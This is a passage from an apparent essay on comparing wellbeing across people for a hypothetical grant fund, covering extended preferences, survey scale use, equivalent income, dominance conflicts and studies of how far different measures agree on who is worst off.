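### Do level comparisons bring difference comparisons with them?

Maximin requires knowing only who is worse off, not by how much. This seems to be a practical advantage, but in *Interpersonal level comparability implies comparability of utility differences* (1984), the economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued that under very general conditions, anyone who can compare levels of wellbeing can also compare differences in wellbeing.

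A simple case makes the claim plausible. Suppose the fund judges that Ana on 9,000 is exactly as well off as Ben on 15,000, and that Ana on 10,000 would be exactly as well off as Ben on 19,000. Then Ana would gain as much from the extra 1,000 as Ben would from the extra 4,000, because both would start at the same level and end at the same level. The case doesn't show how to compare gains in different parts of the range, such as a rise from very bad to bad for Chloe and a rise from good to very good for Ben. In a 1985 comment, Jean-Yves Jaffray denied that the one kind of comparison implies the other, and Ng (1989) defended the claim in a reply.

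D'Aspremont and Gevers similarly conclude that once comparisons between people are possible at all, collecting only information about levels saves no effort, so ease of collection is not a good reason to choose leximin. If they are right, the fund should choose between maximin and a prioritarian sum on moral grounds, not because one seems to need less data.

### Extended preferences

The economist John Harsanyi tried to base comparisons of wellbeing between people on extended preferences. An ordinary preference ranks options for the person who has it, while an extended preference ranks whole lives, including whose life it is and what that person wants. For example, Dev might prefer being Ana, with her income and tastes, to being Chloe, with hers. Such a preference compares the two people's levels of wellbeing, and preferences between gambles on such lives would also compare differences in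 wellbeing.

It may seem to make no sense for Dev to prefer being Ana, because he can't be her. Adler therefore treats extended preferences between different people as judgements about which of them is better off. In *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, Greaves and Lederman (2016) reply that people can prefer what they know to be false. For example, someone who is ill can prefer to be well. They also think Adler's version gives up the original aim of explaining who is better off by appealing to preferences.

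Harsanyi thought that everyone would have the same extended preferences if the lives were described fully enough. People's tastes differ because of their genes and upbringing, so he included those causes in the description of each life. The philosopher John Broome replied with the example of Olga, who values intellectual achievement and would rather be an academic, and Neil, who values high earnings and would rather be a banker. Their upbringings may explain this difference, but their extended preferences would still differ. Olga would still prefer an academic's life, including the upbringing that produces a love of learning, to a banker's life, including the upbringing that produces a love of money.

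This disagreement can make a ranking of lives go round in a circle. Suppose Olga and Neil agree that Olga would be the more successful banker of the two and Neil the more successful academic. Then:

1. Olga prefers being an academic to being a banker, so Olga the academic is better off than Olga the banker.
2. Both would rather be Olga the banker than Neil the banker, so Olga the banker is better off than Neil the banker.
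3. Neil prefers being a banker to being an academic, so Neil the banker is better off than Neil the academic.
4. Both would rather be Neil the academic than Olga the academic, so Neil the academic is better off than Olga the academic, which completes the circle.

The first and third steps follow each person's preferences about their own life, and the second and fourth follow extended preferences that everyone shares. Greaves and Lederman argue that a supporter of extended preferences can respond in three ways, all of them bad.

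One option is to let the combined ranking override people's own preferences. Olga might then count as better off working in a bank even though she would rather be an academic. This option abandons the idea that how well people's lives go is determined by what they themselves prefer.

Another approach is to require that fully informed, rational people never rank two lives in a way that contradicts the facts about which is better. Then if two such people disagree about a pair of lives, neither life can be better and the two can't be equally good. In a whole country, someone will disagree with the rest about almost any pair. If even one fully informed, rational person thought education was a curse, we could not say that a longer education makes an otherwise identical life better.

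The last option is to require that rational preferences match those facts exactly, so that all rational people agree. This makes the theory circular, because one life is better than another if rational people prefer it, and people are rational only if they prefer the better life. It also means that working out what Olga would want if she were rational requires considering everyone else, and the answer may be far from anything she values now.

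The argument is a serious problem for the view that wellbeing is only the satisfaction of preferences, but it is less of a problem for other views. Someone who thinks wellbeing is pleasure can compare people's brain states, at least in principle, and someone who thinks it consists of a list of good things can compare their circumstances. The fund could also ask a panel which person's life they would least like to have and use the answers as evidence of who is worst off, without holding that the panel's preferences determine who is worst off.

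### Other bases for comparison

Greaves and Lederman suggest two alternatives for those who still want to start from preferences. The first compares people by where an option ranks in each person's own order of preference. If Ana and Ben each rank their present life third from the bottom of all the lives they could have, they count as equally well off. But a ranking doesn't show how much anyone cares, so someone who is nearly indifferent between all the options gets the same range of scores as someone who cares enormously which one they get. The second takes it as a basic fact that some people want things more strongly than others do. People talk this way when they say that one child wants ice cream more than another does, but few philosophers have developed the idea.

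Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Weighted Utilitarianism*, revive the economist Francis Edgeworth's 1881 suggestion to use the smallest change a person can notice as the unit of wellbeing. If the smallest weekly gain Ana would notice is 10 and the smallest Chloe would notice is 50, those two sums count as equal gains. Argenziano and Gilboa argue that consumers' choices supply enough information to find these units. The method compares differences in wellbeing, so it supports a weighted sum, but it can't show whose level is lower, which maximin requires. It may also favour people merely because they notice smaller changes.

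### Comparing some people and not others

Most of these proposals aim to compare everyone with everyone else. Pivato instead proposes a partial ordering, one that leaves some pairs of people unranked, as Gibbard did for primary goods. In his example, Zara and her family are healthy and safe, while Juan and his family are suffering in a concentration camp. Zara is better off by any account of wellbeing. If both families lived in similar conditions, there might be no fact precise enough to settle whether Zara or Juan was better off.

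Pivato's evidence that people can make such comparisons comes partly from how they think about themselves. People remember being happier after leaving a job, and they choose between futures in which they would have different tastes and personalities. He argues that a person who changes deeply enough becomes, for this purpose, a different person, so someone who makes these judgements is already comparing two minds. To assess therapy for Chloe, the fund would also have to compare her present self with a later self who might want different things. But Chloe will remember her present self and has no such access to Dev's mind, so her ability to compare her own past and future is weaker evidence that anyone can compare her wellbeing with his.

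Rough comparisons of gains can also settle some decisions. Sen asked whether Nero's gain from the burning of Rome could have outweighed the losses of all the other Romans. We can answer without knowing exactly how his gain compares with each of their losses. In Sen's model, the weight on each person's gains can lie anywhere within a range, and one option beats another only if it wins at every weight in the range.

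Suppose a point on Chloe's scale is worth between half a point and two points on Ben's. If the fund could give Chloe 4 points or Ben 1, Chloe should get the help, because her gain would be worth between 2 and 8 of Ben's points. If it could give Chloe 4 points or Ben 5, this range would not settle who should get the help. *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2009) shows that even very weak assumptions of this kind can narrow the choice to a fairly small set of options. Such assumptions are most useful for decisions with large stakes, such as disaster relief, and least useful to a fund whose applicants are all in moderate difficulty.

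### Whether one person's 5 is another's 7

*The comparability of subjective scales*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists four conditions that must hold, at least on average, for people's survey scores to be fully comparable. The feeling itself must come in amounts, each step on the scale must represent the same amount, each person must use the scale in the same way over time, and different people must use it in the same way. Developers who train language models on ratings from many people also face the problem that different people may use a scale differently.

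The anchoring vignette method tests whether people use a scale alike by asking them to rate an invented person's life as well as their own. If Ben gives the invented person a 7 and Dev gives a 5, the fund might treat Ben's 7 as equal to Dev's 5. The economist Angus Deaton objected that readers may differ in how much they sympathise with the invented person, and may fill in missing details from their own lives, in which case Ben and Dev would be rating two different people.

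Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, added questions that are less open to interpretation. They asked 3,358 online workers in the United States to rate, from 0 to 100, how dark a circle was, how curved some lines were and how large a region was on an invented map. They call these calibration questions because the right answer is the same for everybody. Each respondent answered nine of them, along with nine vignettes and 33 questions about their own wellbeing.

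People who rated the shapes higher also tended to rate their own lives higher, though the correlation was only 0.12, compared with 0.39 for the vignettes. The higher correlation for the vignettes may mean that they come closer to how people rate wellbeing, or it may reflect the problem Deaton described.

Benjamin and colleagues found that they could describe most differences in scale use with two numbers for each person. A shifter moves all of someone's ratings up or down, and a stretcher spreads them out or squeezes them together:

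rating = shifter + stretcher × the rating an average person would give

Suppose Dev and Chloe each rate their wellbeing on a scale of 0 to 10. Dev has a shifter of 2 and a stretcher of 1, so his rating of 5 corresponds to an average person's 3. Chloe uses extreme numbers and has a shifter of −5 and a stretcher of 2, so her rating of 2 corresponds to an average person's 3.5. Dev is therefore worse off than Chloe.

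After Benjamin and colleagues adjusted for differences in how people use the response scale and for random errors in answering, the variance of wellbeing across people fell by more than half. About three-fifths of the variation in scale use came from a general habit that affected answers to all kinds of question. When people answered again about seven weeks later, nearly 90 percent of the variance in stretchers (how widely people spread their answers) had persisted, but only about half of the variance in shifters (how high or low they tend to answer). A change in how someone uses the scale could therefore look like adaptation to their circumstances.

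Adjusting for differences in how people use the scale barely changed how life satisfaction varied with age, income and other characteristics, but it changed several of the results for anxiety. This is because different groups used the scale similarly around 70, near the average for life satisfaction, but differed more around 55. These findings are reassuring for research on averages, but less so for a fund that gives priority to people with unusually low ratings.

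Benjamin and colleagues warn against using a few calibration questions to correct an individual's score, as the fund might want to do for each applicant. With a realistic number of questions, the corrected score for one person is biased and noisy. The researchers' methods are for correcting averages and other statistics for groups. The fund also couldn't rely on a standard correction for, say, age or education, because people in the same group differed a great deal in how they used the scale.

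### Whether the steps are equal

Even if everyone used the scale alike, the step from 2 to 3 might represent a bigger change than the step from 7 to 8. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026) asked people in the United States and Britain to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, then place a slider for each number along a line so that the gaps matched how they had understood the scale. The sliders started in random positions, so nobody could produce equal steps by leaving them alone.

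Kaiser and Lepinteur measured unevenness with an index that is 0 when all the steps are equal and 1 when a single step covers the whole scale. Among the 883 people who passed their checks, the average was 0.174, and very few scored above 0.5. About 36 percent said they had meant the steps to be exactly equal. Other methods gave averages between about 0.12 and 0.24.

Kaiser and Lepinteur describe this as mild, but it isn't negligible. The index is the standard deviation of the step lengths divided by its largest possible value, which on this scale is three times the average step length. An index of 0.174 therefore means that steps typically differ from the average length by about half that length.

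To see how such unevenness affects research, they repeated the analyses in 73 published papers on wellbeing, which contain 28,522 estimates of how something like income or marriage relates to people's ratings. Changing the spacing of the scale by a plausible amount could reverse the direction of the relationship for about 25 percent of the estimates, but this almost never happened among the main results that were statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

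Effect sizes were much less stable. Assuming equal steps, American data imply that someone on the median income would need about $226,000 a year to make up for being unemployed. Allowing for slightly uneven steps gives a range of $186,000 to $312,000. *A Happy Probability* (2024) concludes from earlier evidence that departures from a perfectly comparable scale are too small to overturn more than a few practical conclusions, if any. It also argues that people who want to convey their feelings accurately have good reason to treat the steps as equal. The newer results support that optimism about whether something is good or bad for people, but not about how good or bad it is.

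### Which errors change who comes last

The table separates errors that can change who has the lowest rating from those that can change how large someone's gain appears to be.

| Error | Can change who is lowest | Can change the size of a gain |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's ratings are too high by the same amount | no | no |
| Everyone uses the same uneven steps | no | yes |
| Different people's ratings are too high or too low by different amounts | yes | no |
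| Some people spread their ratings out more than others | yes | yes |
| People make random mistakes | yes | yes |

The first error still matters to a fund that adds up square roots, as options A and B showed. The second is harmless under maximin or leximin but can mislead a fund that compares gains. In the earlier choice between therapy for Chloe and a scooter for Ben, she would have gained 4 WELLBYs and he would have gained 5. If the steps between 2 and 4 are each 1.3 times as large as the step from 7 to 8, her gain becomes 5.2 and the plain total favours her. Given Kaiser and Lepinteur's findings, steps that uneven would not be unusual. The third error can lead a fund to identify the wrong person as worst off, but it cancels out when the fund subtracts someone's rating before the grant from their rating after it.

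But people's steps are uneven in different ways, which can also make the wrong person appear worst off. Suppose Chloe and Dev agree on what 0 and 10 mean, and each has steps of average unevenness. At worst, her 2 could stand for as much as 4.1 on an even scale and his 5 for as little as 2.4. That would require large steps at the bottom of her scale and small ones at the bottom of his, which is possible but would be quite a coincidence.

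The fund can allow for all this by treating each rating as a range, much as Pivato suggests. If every rating is off by less than 1.5 points, Chloe is the lowest of the four, because her true figure is below 3.5 and Dev's is above it. Dev may not be the second lowest, because Ana and Ben, at 7, are only 2 points above him. The fund could give a single grant to Chloe with some confidence, but it would need more evidence to choose a second recipient.

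## Equivalent income: weighing a life by the person's own priorities

A fund that ranks its applicants by equivalent income asks Chloe and Dev how much income each would give up for perfect health, and uses the answers to combine each person's income and health into one sum of money. It therefore doesn't need to know whether Chloe's 2 out of 10 describes a worse life than Dev's 5.

### From an indifference curve to a sum of money

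Equivalent income is the income that, together with perfect health, a person would find exactly as good as their present life. In symbols, it is the y* for which

(y, h) ~ (y*, 100)

where y is the person's present income, h is their health score out of 100, and ~ means that they find the two lives equally good. Adler and Decancq (2021), in *Well-Being Measurement*, allow for other conditions too, such as company or the quality of the environment, each with its own reference level.

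Dev has an income of 16,000 and a health score of 60. Suppose he would find an income of 11,000 with a score of 80, or 6,000 with a score of 100, just as good. On a graph with health along the bottom and income up the side, the line through these three points is one of Dev's indifference curves. His equivalent income is the income on that curve where health is 100, which is 6,000. The same method gives 8,000 for Ana, 18,000 for Ben and 36,000 for Chloe, so Dev is the worst off.

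The measure only requires people to compare lives they might lead themselves, so it avoids extended preferences about being someone else. Adler and Decancq defend such measures on the principles that a person is better off in the life they prefer and that two people with the same circumstances and priorities are equally well off.

Life satisfaction can violate the second principle. An optimist may report higher life satisfaction than a pessimist, even though both would prefer the pessimist's income and health. A fund that puts the pessimist first would then go against the preference they share. *Happiness, Equivalent Incomes and Respect for Individual Preferences* (Decancq, Fleurbaey and Schokkaert, 2015) proposes equivalent income partly to avoid such conflicts.

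### Finding out what people would give up

The simplest way to learn someone's priorities is to ask. *Preference Elicitation Methods and Equivalent Income* (2026), a review, describes surveys that ask people how much less they would have been willing to spend over the past year in return for perfect health. In a newer technique, researchers offer people a series of choices. They would first ask Dev whether he would rather keep his present life or have perfect health on half his income, 8,000. He would choose perfect health. He would keep his present life if the alternative were perfect health on 4,000, and he would find the two lives equally good at 6,000, halfway between those amounts.

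Many people find such questions hard or objectionable. In one survey, 20 percent of 435 respondents said they would not have given up any income to avoid their health problems of the past year. If Dev gave that answer on principle and the fund recorded the amount he would give up as zero, his equivalent income would be 16,000, twice Ana's. In another study, some people couldn't see why better health should leave them with less to spend, since healthy people can earn more.

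People may also overstate what they would pay. In studies that compare stated with actual payments, mostly for environmental benefits, the stated amounts are typically about 1.4 times as large. If all four applicants overstated by that much, Dev's equivalent income would be about 8,860 and Ana's about 8,290, which would make Ana the worst off. But the bias may be different for health. Surveys of how much people value lower risks of death tend to give smaller amounts than studies of actual choices do.

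Studying people's actual choices avoids the need for hypothetical questions, and economists have used this method to estimate how people value longer lives and different kinds of work. The method assumes that people know what they are choosing and have real alternatives. Someone who takes a dangerous job because nobody else would hire them will look as if they don't care much about safety. Dev also never chose his level of health, so his past choices may not show how much he values being healthy.

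Researchers can instead infer priorities from life satisfaction surveys. They estimate how much ratings tend to rise with income and with health, then work out how much income would make up for a given loss of health. Suppose they find that

life satisfaction = a + 0.5 × ln(income) + 0.01 × health

where ln is the natural logarithm and a covers everything else, including a person's tendency to give high or low ratings. Setting the satisfaction of a person's present life equal to that of a life with perfect health removes a from the equation and gives

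equivalent income = income × e^(−0.02 × (100 − health))

Someone who rates everything two points too high therefore still gets the same equivalent income. The table shows the results for the four applicants, first with this formula and then with an income coefficient of 1 instead of 0.5.

| Income coefficient | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev | Worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7,369 | 6,541 | 29,633 | 7,189 | Ben |
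| 1 | 8,144 | 12,529 | 34,428 | 10,725 | Ana |

Neither row puts Dev last, because the formula gives everyone the same priorities. Researchers can estimate separate coefficients for groups, such as men and women or old and young, but not for each individual. The method therefore loses much of the appeal of equivalent income.

The difference between the rows matters too, because the income coefficient is hard to estimate. Being satisfied may lead people to earn more, and studies that correct for this find considerably larger coefficients. The method also assumes that people always give higher ratings to the lives they prefer, which researchers can't test directly. Many people think about their families as well as themselves when they rate their lives.

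### The choice of reference level

The definition uses perfect health as its reference level, but the fund could choose another. The next table assumes that each person values every point of health equally, at 100 for Ana, about 92 for Ben, about 267 for Chloe and 250 for Dev. People healthier than the reference level have an equivalent income above their actual income, because they would want compensation for worse health.

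| Reference health | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev | Worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8,000 | 18,000 | 36,000 | 6,000 | Dev |
| 80 | 10,000 | 19,846 | 41,333 | 11,000 | Ana |
| 60 | 12,000 | 21,692 | 46,667 | 16,000 | Ana |

Dev is worst off if the reference level is above about 87, and Ana is worst off at the lower levels in the table. Surveys can't show which level is right, because the choice is an ethical one. With a level of 100, the fund compares people by the incomes they would accept if they were healthy, and with a level of 60, by the incomes they would accept if they all had moderately poor health.

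The economists Marc Fleurbaey and Erik Schokkaert argue for using perfect health as the reference level because healthy people's wellbeing can be compared by income alone. Suppose two healthy people each earn 20,000, and one values a point of health at 250 and the other at 100. With a reference level of 60, their equivalent incomes are 30,000 and 24,000, so the fund would give priority to the second person only because they value health less, even though both are healthy. With a reference level of 100, or perfect health, both have an equivalent income of 20,000.

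Setting one reference level for everyone, as with perfect health, is less natural for things like company, because some people want a lot of it and others want little. The reference level can instead be the amount each person considers ideal.

Choosing perfect health still favours some tastes over others. If two people have the same income and illness, the one who cares more about health will have the lower equivalent income and get priority. Ben has the worst health of the four, but he would give up relatively little income to improve it. If he valued each point of health as highly as Dev does, his equivalent income would be 7,750 instead of 18,000, and he would rank below Ana.

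Defenders can reply that an illness really is a greater loss to someone who cares more about health. Critics can answer that this brings back the problem of expensive tastes, since Dev gets help partly because he is harder to compensate. The defenders' reply is most convincing if people's priorities reflect what they want to do with their lives, and less so if Ben cares little about health only because he gave up hope of recovering years ago. Adapting to hardship can distort equivalent income if it changes people's priorities, but not if it changes only their feelings. Adler and Decancq would correct priorities that are inconsistent or rest on false information, though they leave open how far such corrections should go.

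### When a transfer to someone worse off looks like a loss

Equivalent income can also give odd results under a prioritarian rule. With the first formula from the satisfaction survey, Chloe's equivalent income is 29,633 and Ben's is 6,541. Moving 1,000 of income from Chloe to Ben lowers hers by 741 but raises his by 273, because in this formula money is less useful to someone in poor health. This lowers the sum of the square roots of their equivalent incomes. A fund that used this sum would therefore reject the transfer, even though Ben has less income, worse health and a far lower equivalent income.

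The economists Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson raised this problem for a closely related measure in 1988 and concluded that the measure was flawed. Adler and Decancq describe two other responses. One is to keep the measure and adopt leximin, which approves every such transfer because it gives absolute priority to the worst-off. The other is to accept that some transfers harm the giver too much to be justified by the recipient's gain. A fund that chooses equivalent income may therefore also have to reconsider its priority rule.

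### Eve and the principle of dominance

Suppose a fifth applicant, Eve, has an income of 15,000 and a health score of 55. She has less of both than Dev, but she would give up only 3,000 for perfect health. Her equivalent income is 12,000 and Dev's is 6,000, so the fund considers her better off than Dev.

This violates dominance, the principle that someone with less in every dimension is worse off. Dominance seems to be the only comparison that needs no weights. Sen, whom Fleurbaey quotes, thought people could recognise having more of every relevant capability as an improvement without first agreeing on how much each capability counts.

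Fleurbaey explains why dominance can mislead when tastes differ: someone can have more of everything and still be far from the mix they want. Dev would gladly exchange his life for one with perfect health and an income of 8,000, but Eve prefers the life she has to that one.

Eve could still object that she is both poorer and sicker than Dev, and that the fund gave him the grant because he minds his illness more. The fund could satisfy her by lowering the reference level of health. If each point of health has a constant value for each person, any reference level below about 67 gives her a lower equivalent income than Dev. But the same problem would then arise for other pairs of people.

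### Why the conflict is general

No measure can always follow both dominance and people's own preferences when those preferences differ. To prove it, take two people, i and j, and two combinations of income and health, A and B. Person i prefers A to B, and person j prefers B to A. Let A′ be slightly more of everything than A, and B′ slightly more of everything than B. If the additions are small enough, i still prefers A to B′ and j still prefers B to A′. Then:

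1. By dominance, j with A′ is better off than i with A.
2. Because i prefers A to B′, i with A is better off than i with B′.
3. By dominance, i with B′ is better off than j with B.
4. Because j prefers B to A′, j with B is better off than j with A′.

Together, the steps imply that j with A′ is better off than j with A′. This is impossible, so at least one step must fail under any consistent measure.

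Dev and Eve can take the places of i and j. Let A be an income of 10,000 with a health score of 90, and B be 16,000 with a score of 60. Dev prefers A and Eve prefers B. Adding 100 to each income and 1 to each health score gives A′ and B′ without changing either preference. The third step fails under equivalent income, because Dev with B′ has an equivalent income of 6,350 and Eve with B has 13,333. The second step fails under an index that values a point of health at 150 for everyone, because the index ranks B′ above A whatever Dev prefers.

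Brun and Tungodden (1998), in *The indexing impasse*, applied this kind of result to Sen's proposal to accept only comparisons that hold under every relevant set of weights. They showed that, unless everyone has identical preferences, even this cautious approach conflicts with the Pareto principle, which ranks one option above another if everyone prefers it. Leaving difficult pairs unranked doesn't remove the conflict, because the cycle uses only comparisons that dominance or someone's own preference already settles.

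In *Minimal relativism, dominance, and standard of living comparisons based on functionings*, Pattanaik and Xu (2007) found a tension between dominance and even minimal respect for the different ways people or communities evaluate lives. According to *Liberal resourcism* (2013), measuring resources leads to the same incoherence if a theory lets each person's idea of a good life determine which of their own possible bundles of resources is better.

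Fleurbaey and Trannoy (2003), in *The impossibility of a Paretian egalitarian*, showed that the conflict extends to redistribution. If preferences differ even slightly, a rule that always approves transfers from someone who has more of everything to someone who has less will clash with the Pareto principle, even though such transfers seem clearly to increase equality. Moving income from Dev to Eve, for example, would equalise what they have but widen the gap between their equivalent incomes.

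### Ways out

One solution is to keep dominance and stop following individual preferences. The fund would then use a composite index with the same weights for everyone. Eve would always rank below Dev, but the index might rate Dev as better off in a life he likes less.

Another option is to keep preferences and apply dominance only within a limited set of lives. Fleurbaey proves that this set must be "thin", meaning that of any two lives in it, one has at least as much of everything as the other. For equivalent income, the set is all lives with perfect health. Within that set, people with higher incomes are better off, whatever their tastes. The fund places everyone else by finding the life in the set that they would consider as good as their own.

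The choice of thin set is another value judgement. The fund could instead take a standard life, say 20,000 a year with perfect health, and ask what fraction of both its income and its health each person would find as good as their present life. If each point of health has a constant value for each person, the answer is 60 percent for Ana and 69 percent for Dev, so Ana would count as worse off than Dev.

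Fleurbaey shows that the same cycle arises when A and B are sets of options, so capability theorists can't avoid it by comparing people's options rather than what they have. He grants that a poorly chosen set does less harm than a poorly chosen bundle, because it still leaves some choice, but he thinks people should also have a say in which options they get.

### Measuring wellbeing by attitudes to risk

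Harsanyi and later Adler developed a measure that also follows people's preferences but uses their choices between gambles. The fund picks a high life and a low life that it judges equally good for everyone, whatever their tastes, and scores them 1 and 0. It then asks each person what chance of the high life, with the low life as the alternative, would be exactly as good as their present life. That chance is their wellbeing score. In symbols,

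wellbeing = (u(present life) − u(low life)) / (u(high life) − u(low life))

where u is a utility function that describes how the person chooses between gambles.

Suppose a cautious person and a bold person have the same income and health, and rank all riskless lives in the same order. The cautious person would give up their present life only for at least a 50 percent chance of the high life, while the bold person would accept 25 percent. Their scores are 0.5 and 0.25, so a fund that gives priority to the worst-off would help the bold person first. The two are equally well off when measured by equivalent income.

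Adler and Decancq report that supporters of equivalent income and of the risk-based measure disagree about whether attitudes to risk should count. Supporters of equivalent income argue that once someone has a particular income and health, no risk remains, so only preferences between lives, not between gambles, matter. Adler replies that people constantly have to choose under uncertainty, and that a full theory of wellbeing should let us judge which gamble is better for them. The risk-based measure also assumes that a gamble with equal chances of gaining and losing the same amount of wellbeing is exactly as good as no gamble. Under that assumption, refusing a fair bet on income shows that the possible gain would add less to wellbeing than the possible loss would take away.

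But someone might refuse the bet simply because they dislike risk, in which case their higher score reflects caution rather than contentment. The measure can even contradict a preference that both people share. If the bold person had slightly more income and slightly better health than the cautious person, both would prefer the bold person's life, yet the bold person's score could still be close to 0.25 and the fund would still give the bold person priority.

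## How often the measures disagree about who is worst off

Each of the four measures in the fund's first table ranks a different applicant last, but the four applicants are invented. In a real population, the measures might agree much more. If poor people were usually also ill and dissatisfied, a fund could use the cheapest measure and still reach most of the people any other measure would identify. Economists have tested this by applying several measures to the same survey and counting how many people rank near the bottom on more than one.

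### Five measures in one German survey

Decancq and Neumann (2014), in *Does the Choice of Well-Being Measure Matter Empirically?*, used the 2010 round of a large German household survey, with 14,027 people aged 25 or over. They ranked everyone in five ways:

- by income after tax, adjusted for household size
- by a composite index of income, health and unemployment
- by life satisfaction from 0 to 10
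- by equivalent income, with perfect health and not being unemployed as the reference levels
- by the risk-based measure, using what people said about their willingness to take risks

The lowest 9.2 percent on each measure counted as worst off, because that was the share of people who rated their lives at 4 or below.

Just over 24 percent of people were worst off on at least one of the five measures, and only 0.87 percent were worst off on all five. The first figure would have been 9.2 percent if the measures had agreed completely, and 46 percent if they had never agreed. The published overlaps imply that about 13 percent of people were worst off on exactly one measure, which is more than half of those who were worst off on any.

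The next table shows what percentage of the people who are worst off on one measure are also worst off on each of the others.

| | Composite index | Life satisfaction | Equivalent income | Risk-based measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 41 | 22 | 30 | 26 |
| Composite index | | 30 | 55 | 52 |
| Life satisfaction | | | 34 | 30 |
| Equivalent income | | | | 80 |

The worst-off groups under two unrelated measures would overlap by about 9 percent by chance. The overlap between income and life satisfaction is higher, but not by much. A program that perfectly predicted every German's income and helped those with the lowest incomes would still miss 78 percent of the least satisfied.

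The groups also differ in ways that are easy to recognise. Each column after the first describes the people worst off on one measure.

| | Everyone | Income | Composite index | Life satisfaction | Equivalent income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income (euros) | 1,705 | 619 | 980 | 1,317 | 1,125 |
| Health (out of 100) | 76 | 71 | 59 | 58 | 37 |
| Life satisfaction (out of 10) | 7.0 | 5.8 | 5.4 | 3.0 | 5.2 |
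| Unemployed (%) | 6 | 33 | 70 | 17 | 24 |
| Disabled (%) | 16 | 18 | 32 | 30 | 59 |
| Little education (%) | 18 | 37 | 30 | 24 | 29 |
| Average age | 54 | 54 | 53 | 55 | 63 |

People with the lowest incomes are often unemployed and often have little education, but their health is close to average. People with the lowest life satisfaction have much higher incomes. They more often feel sad and have a less positive attitude towards themselves, which makes them similar to Chloe. Most people with the lowest equivalent incomes are disabled, and most draw a pension. Nearly the same people are worst off by the risk-based measure, though they are more willing to take risks.

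The weights in the composite index explain why most of the people it ranks as worst off are unemployed. Decancq and Neumann derived them using a statistical procedure that finds the combination of the three dimensions that varies most between people. The weights are 0.41 for income, 0.35 for employment and 0.24 for health. Becoming unemployed therefore lowers a person's score by more than falling from perfect health to the worst health on the scale, a weighting that a public meeting would be unlikely to choose.

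Decancq and Neumann also compared how the measures rank the whole sample, using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.51 between income and the composite index, and only 0.25 between income and life satisfaction. It was above 0.9 between the composite index and equivalent income, although those two measures share only 55 percent of their worst-off. The composite index puts every unemployed person near the bottom, while equivalent income spreads the same people across the lower half. A developer who compared two measures only by their overall correlation could easily miss this kind of disagreement, because it affects few people outside the group the system is supposed to find.

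### Other countries

The British results are similar. Ta (2021), in *Preferences and Equivalent Income in the UK*, used repeated survey interviews with the same people between 2009 and 2020. About 25 percent of the interviews in the lowest tenth by equivalent income (9,077 of 36,639) were also in the lowest tenth by income. The correlation was 0.53 between income and equivalent income, 0.28 between equivalent income and life satisfaction, and 0.12 between income and life satisfaction.

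The measures agree slightly less in Britain than in Germany. Of those in the lowest tenth on one measure, 25 percent in Britain and 30 percent in Germany are also in the lowest tenth on the other. Ta describes the British overlap as higher than the German one, but Ta's figure of 14 percent is a share of the interviews in the lowest tenth on at least one measure, whereas Decancq and Neumann's figures are shares of the whole population.

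*Measuring multidimensional well-being when preferences differ* (Burone and Decancq, 2023) found that only 0.8 percent of 2,288 adults in the Netherlands were worst off by all three measures it compared: income, equivalent income and life satisfaction. Decancq and colleagues compared household spending, life satisfaction and equivalent income in Russian data for 1995 to 2003, and again found that the worst-off group differed depending on the measure.

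The same pattern appears outside Europe and with other measures. Laderchi, Saith and Stewart (2003) compared four definitions of poverty in Peru and India: one based on money, one on capabilities, one on social exclusion, and one on participatory methods, in which people help to define poverty themselves. Decancq and Neumann report that this comparison also found a significant lack of overlap.

### Error, modelling choices and real differences

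Some of this disagreement could come from errors in the data. If so, better surveys would reduce it, and the choice of measure would matter less than it seems. None of these studies separates error from other causes, but their figures give some idea of how much each contributes.

Survey answers contain errors. Fleurbaey, Schokkaert and Decancq (2008), in *What good is happiness?*, point out that people asked about their satisfaction have little time to think, and that their mood that day or the interviewer's good looks may affect the answer. Income figures are unreliable too, especially at the bottom. In the 7,110 British interviews with the lowest incomes, monthly income averaged 234 pounds, but the same group's average over three years was 808 pounds. Many of these people were probably having an unusual year or had given the wrong figure.

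But errors would have to be very large to explain a correlation as low as 0.25. Benjamin and colleagues' American data suggested that differences in scale use and random mistakes make up more than half of the variation in reported wellbeing. If half of the variation in the German ratings were noise of this kind, unrelated to income, and the incomes were exact, removing the noise would raise the correlation only to about 0.35.

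The composite index and equivalent income disagree on 45 percent of the people they identify as worst off because they weigh the facts differently, not because of errors in the data. Both start from the same three facts about each person, so any mistake in those facts enters both. Part of the difference in weighting is deliberate, since the composite index applies the same weights to everyone and equivalent income is meant to reflect people's own priorities. The rest depends on how well researchers can estimate those priorities.

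The British estimates seem implausible. Like Decancq and Neumann, Ta inferred people's priorities from life satisfaction ratings. In Ta's main model, an employed graduate whose health is "good" rather than "very good" has an equivalent income of 1.7 percent of actual income. This would mean that someone on 2,000 pounds a month would be just as content with 34 pounds and slightly better health. The German estimates have the same problem. They imply that the people with the lowest equivalent incomes would pay an average of 5,764 euros a month for perfect health, about five times what they have. When Burone and Decancq asked Dutch people directly about their own lives, respondents were willing to give up an average of 24 percent of their income for perfect health and perfect social relations together.

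Modelling choices can also reverse a ranking. Ta calculated equivalent incomes in six ways, changing the statistical method, the definition of income or the set of people included. In three of the six versions, an unemployed graduate in very good health is worse off than an employed graduate in good health with the same income. In the other three, the unemployed graduate is better off. The large share of disabled people among those with the lowest equivalent incomes may therefore partly reflect a method that exaggerates how much income people would trade for health.

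Most of the disagreement between income and life satisfaction is probably real, because neither measure depends on a model of this kind. Random mistakes would also tend to make the groups at the bottom look more like everyone else, and therefore more like one another. Such mistakes wouldn't give one group twice the income of the other and much worse health.

Fleurbaey and colleagues give an example in which the measures would disagree even with perfect data. They compare an average person in Iceland, with a life expectancy of 81.5 years, and an average person in Sierra Leone, with a life expectancy of 41.8 years and about a forty-fifth of the income. If both have adapted to their circumstances, they could be equally satisfied and still both strongly prefer the Icelander's life. A satisfaction survey would then rank them as equals, while equivalent income would rank the person in Sierra Leone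 as worse off.

### People who cannot say what they would give up

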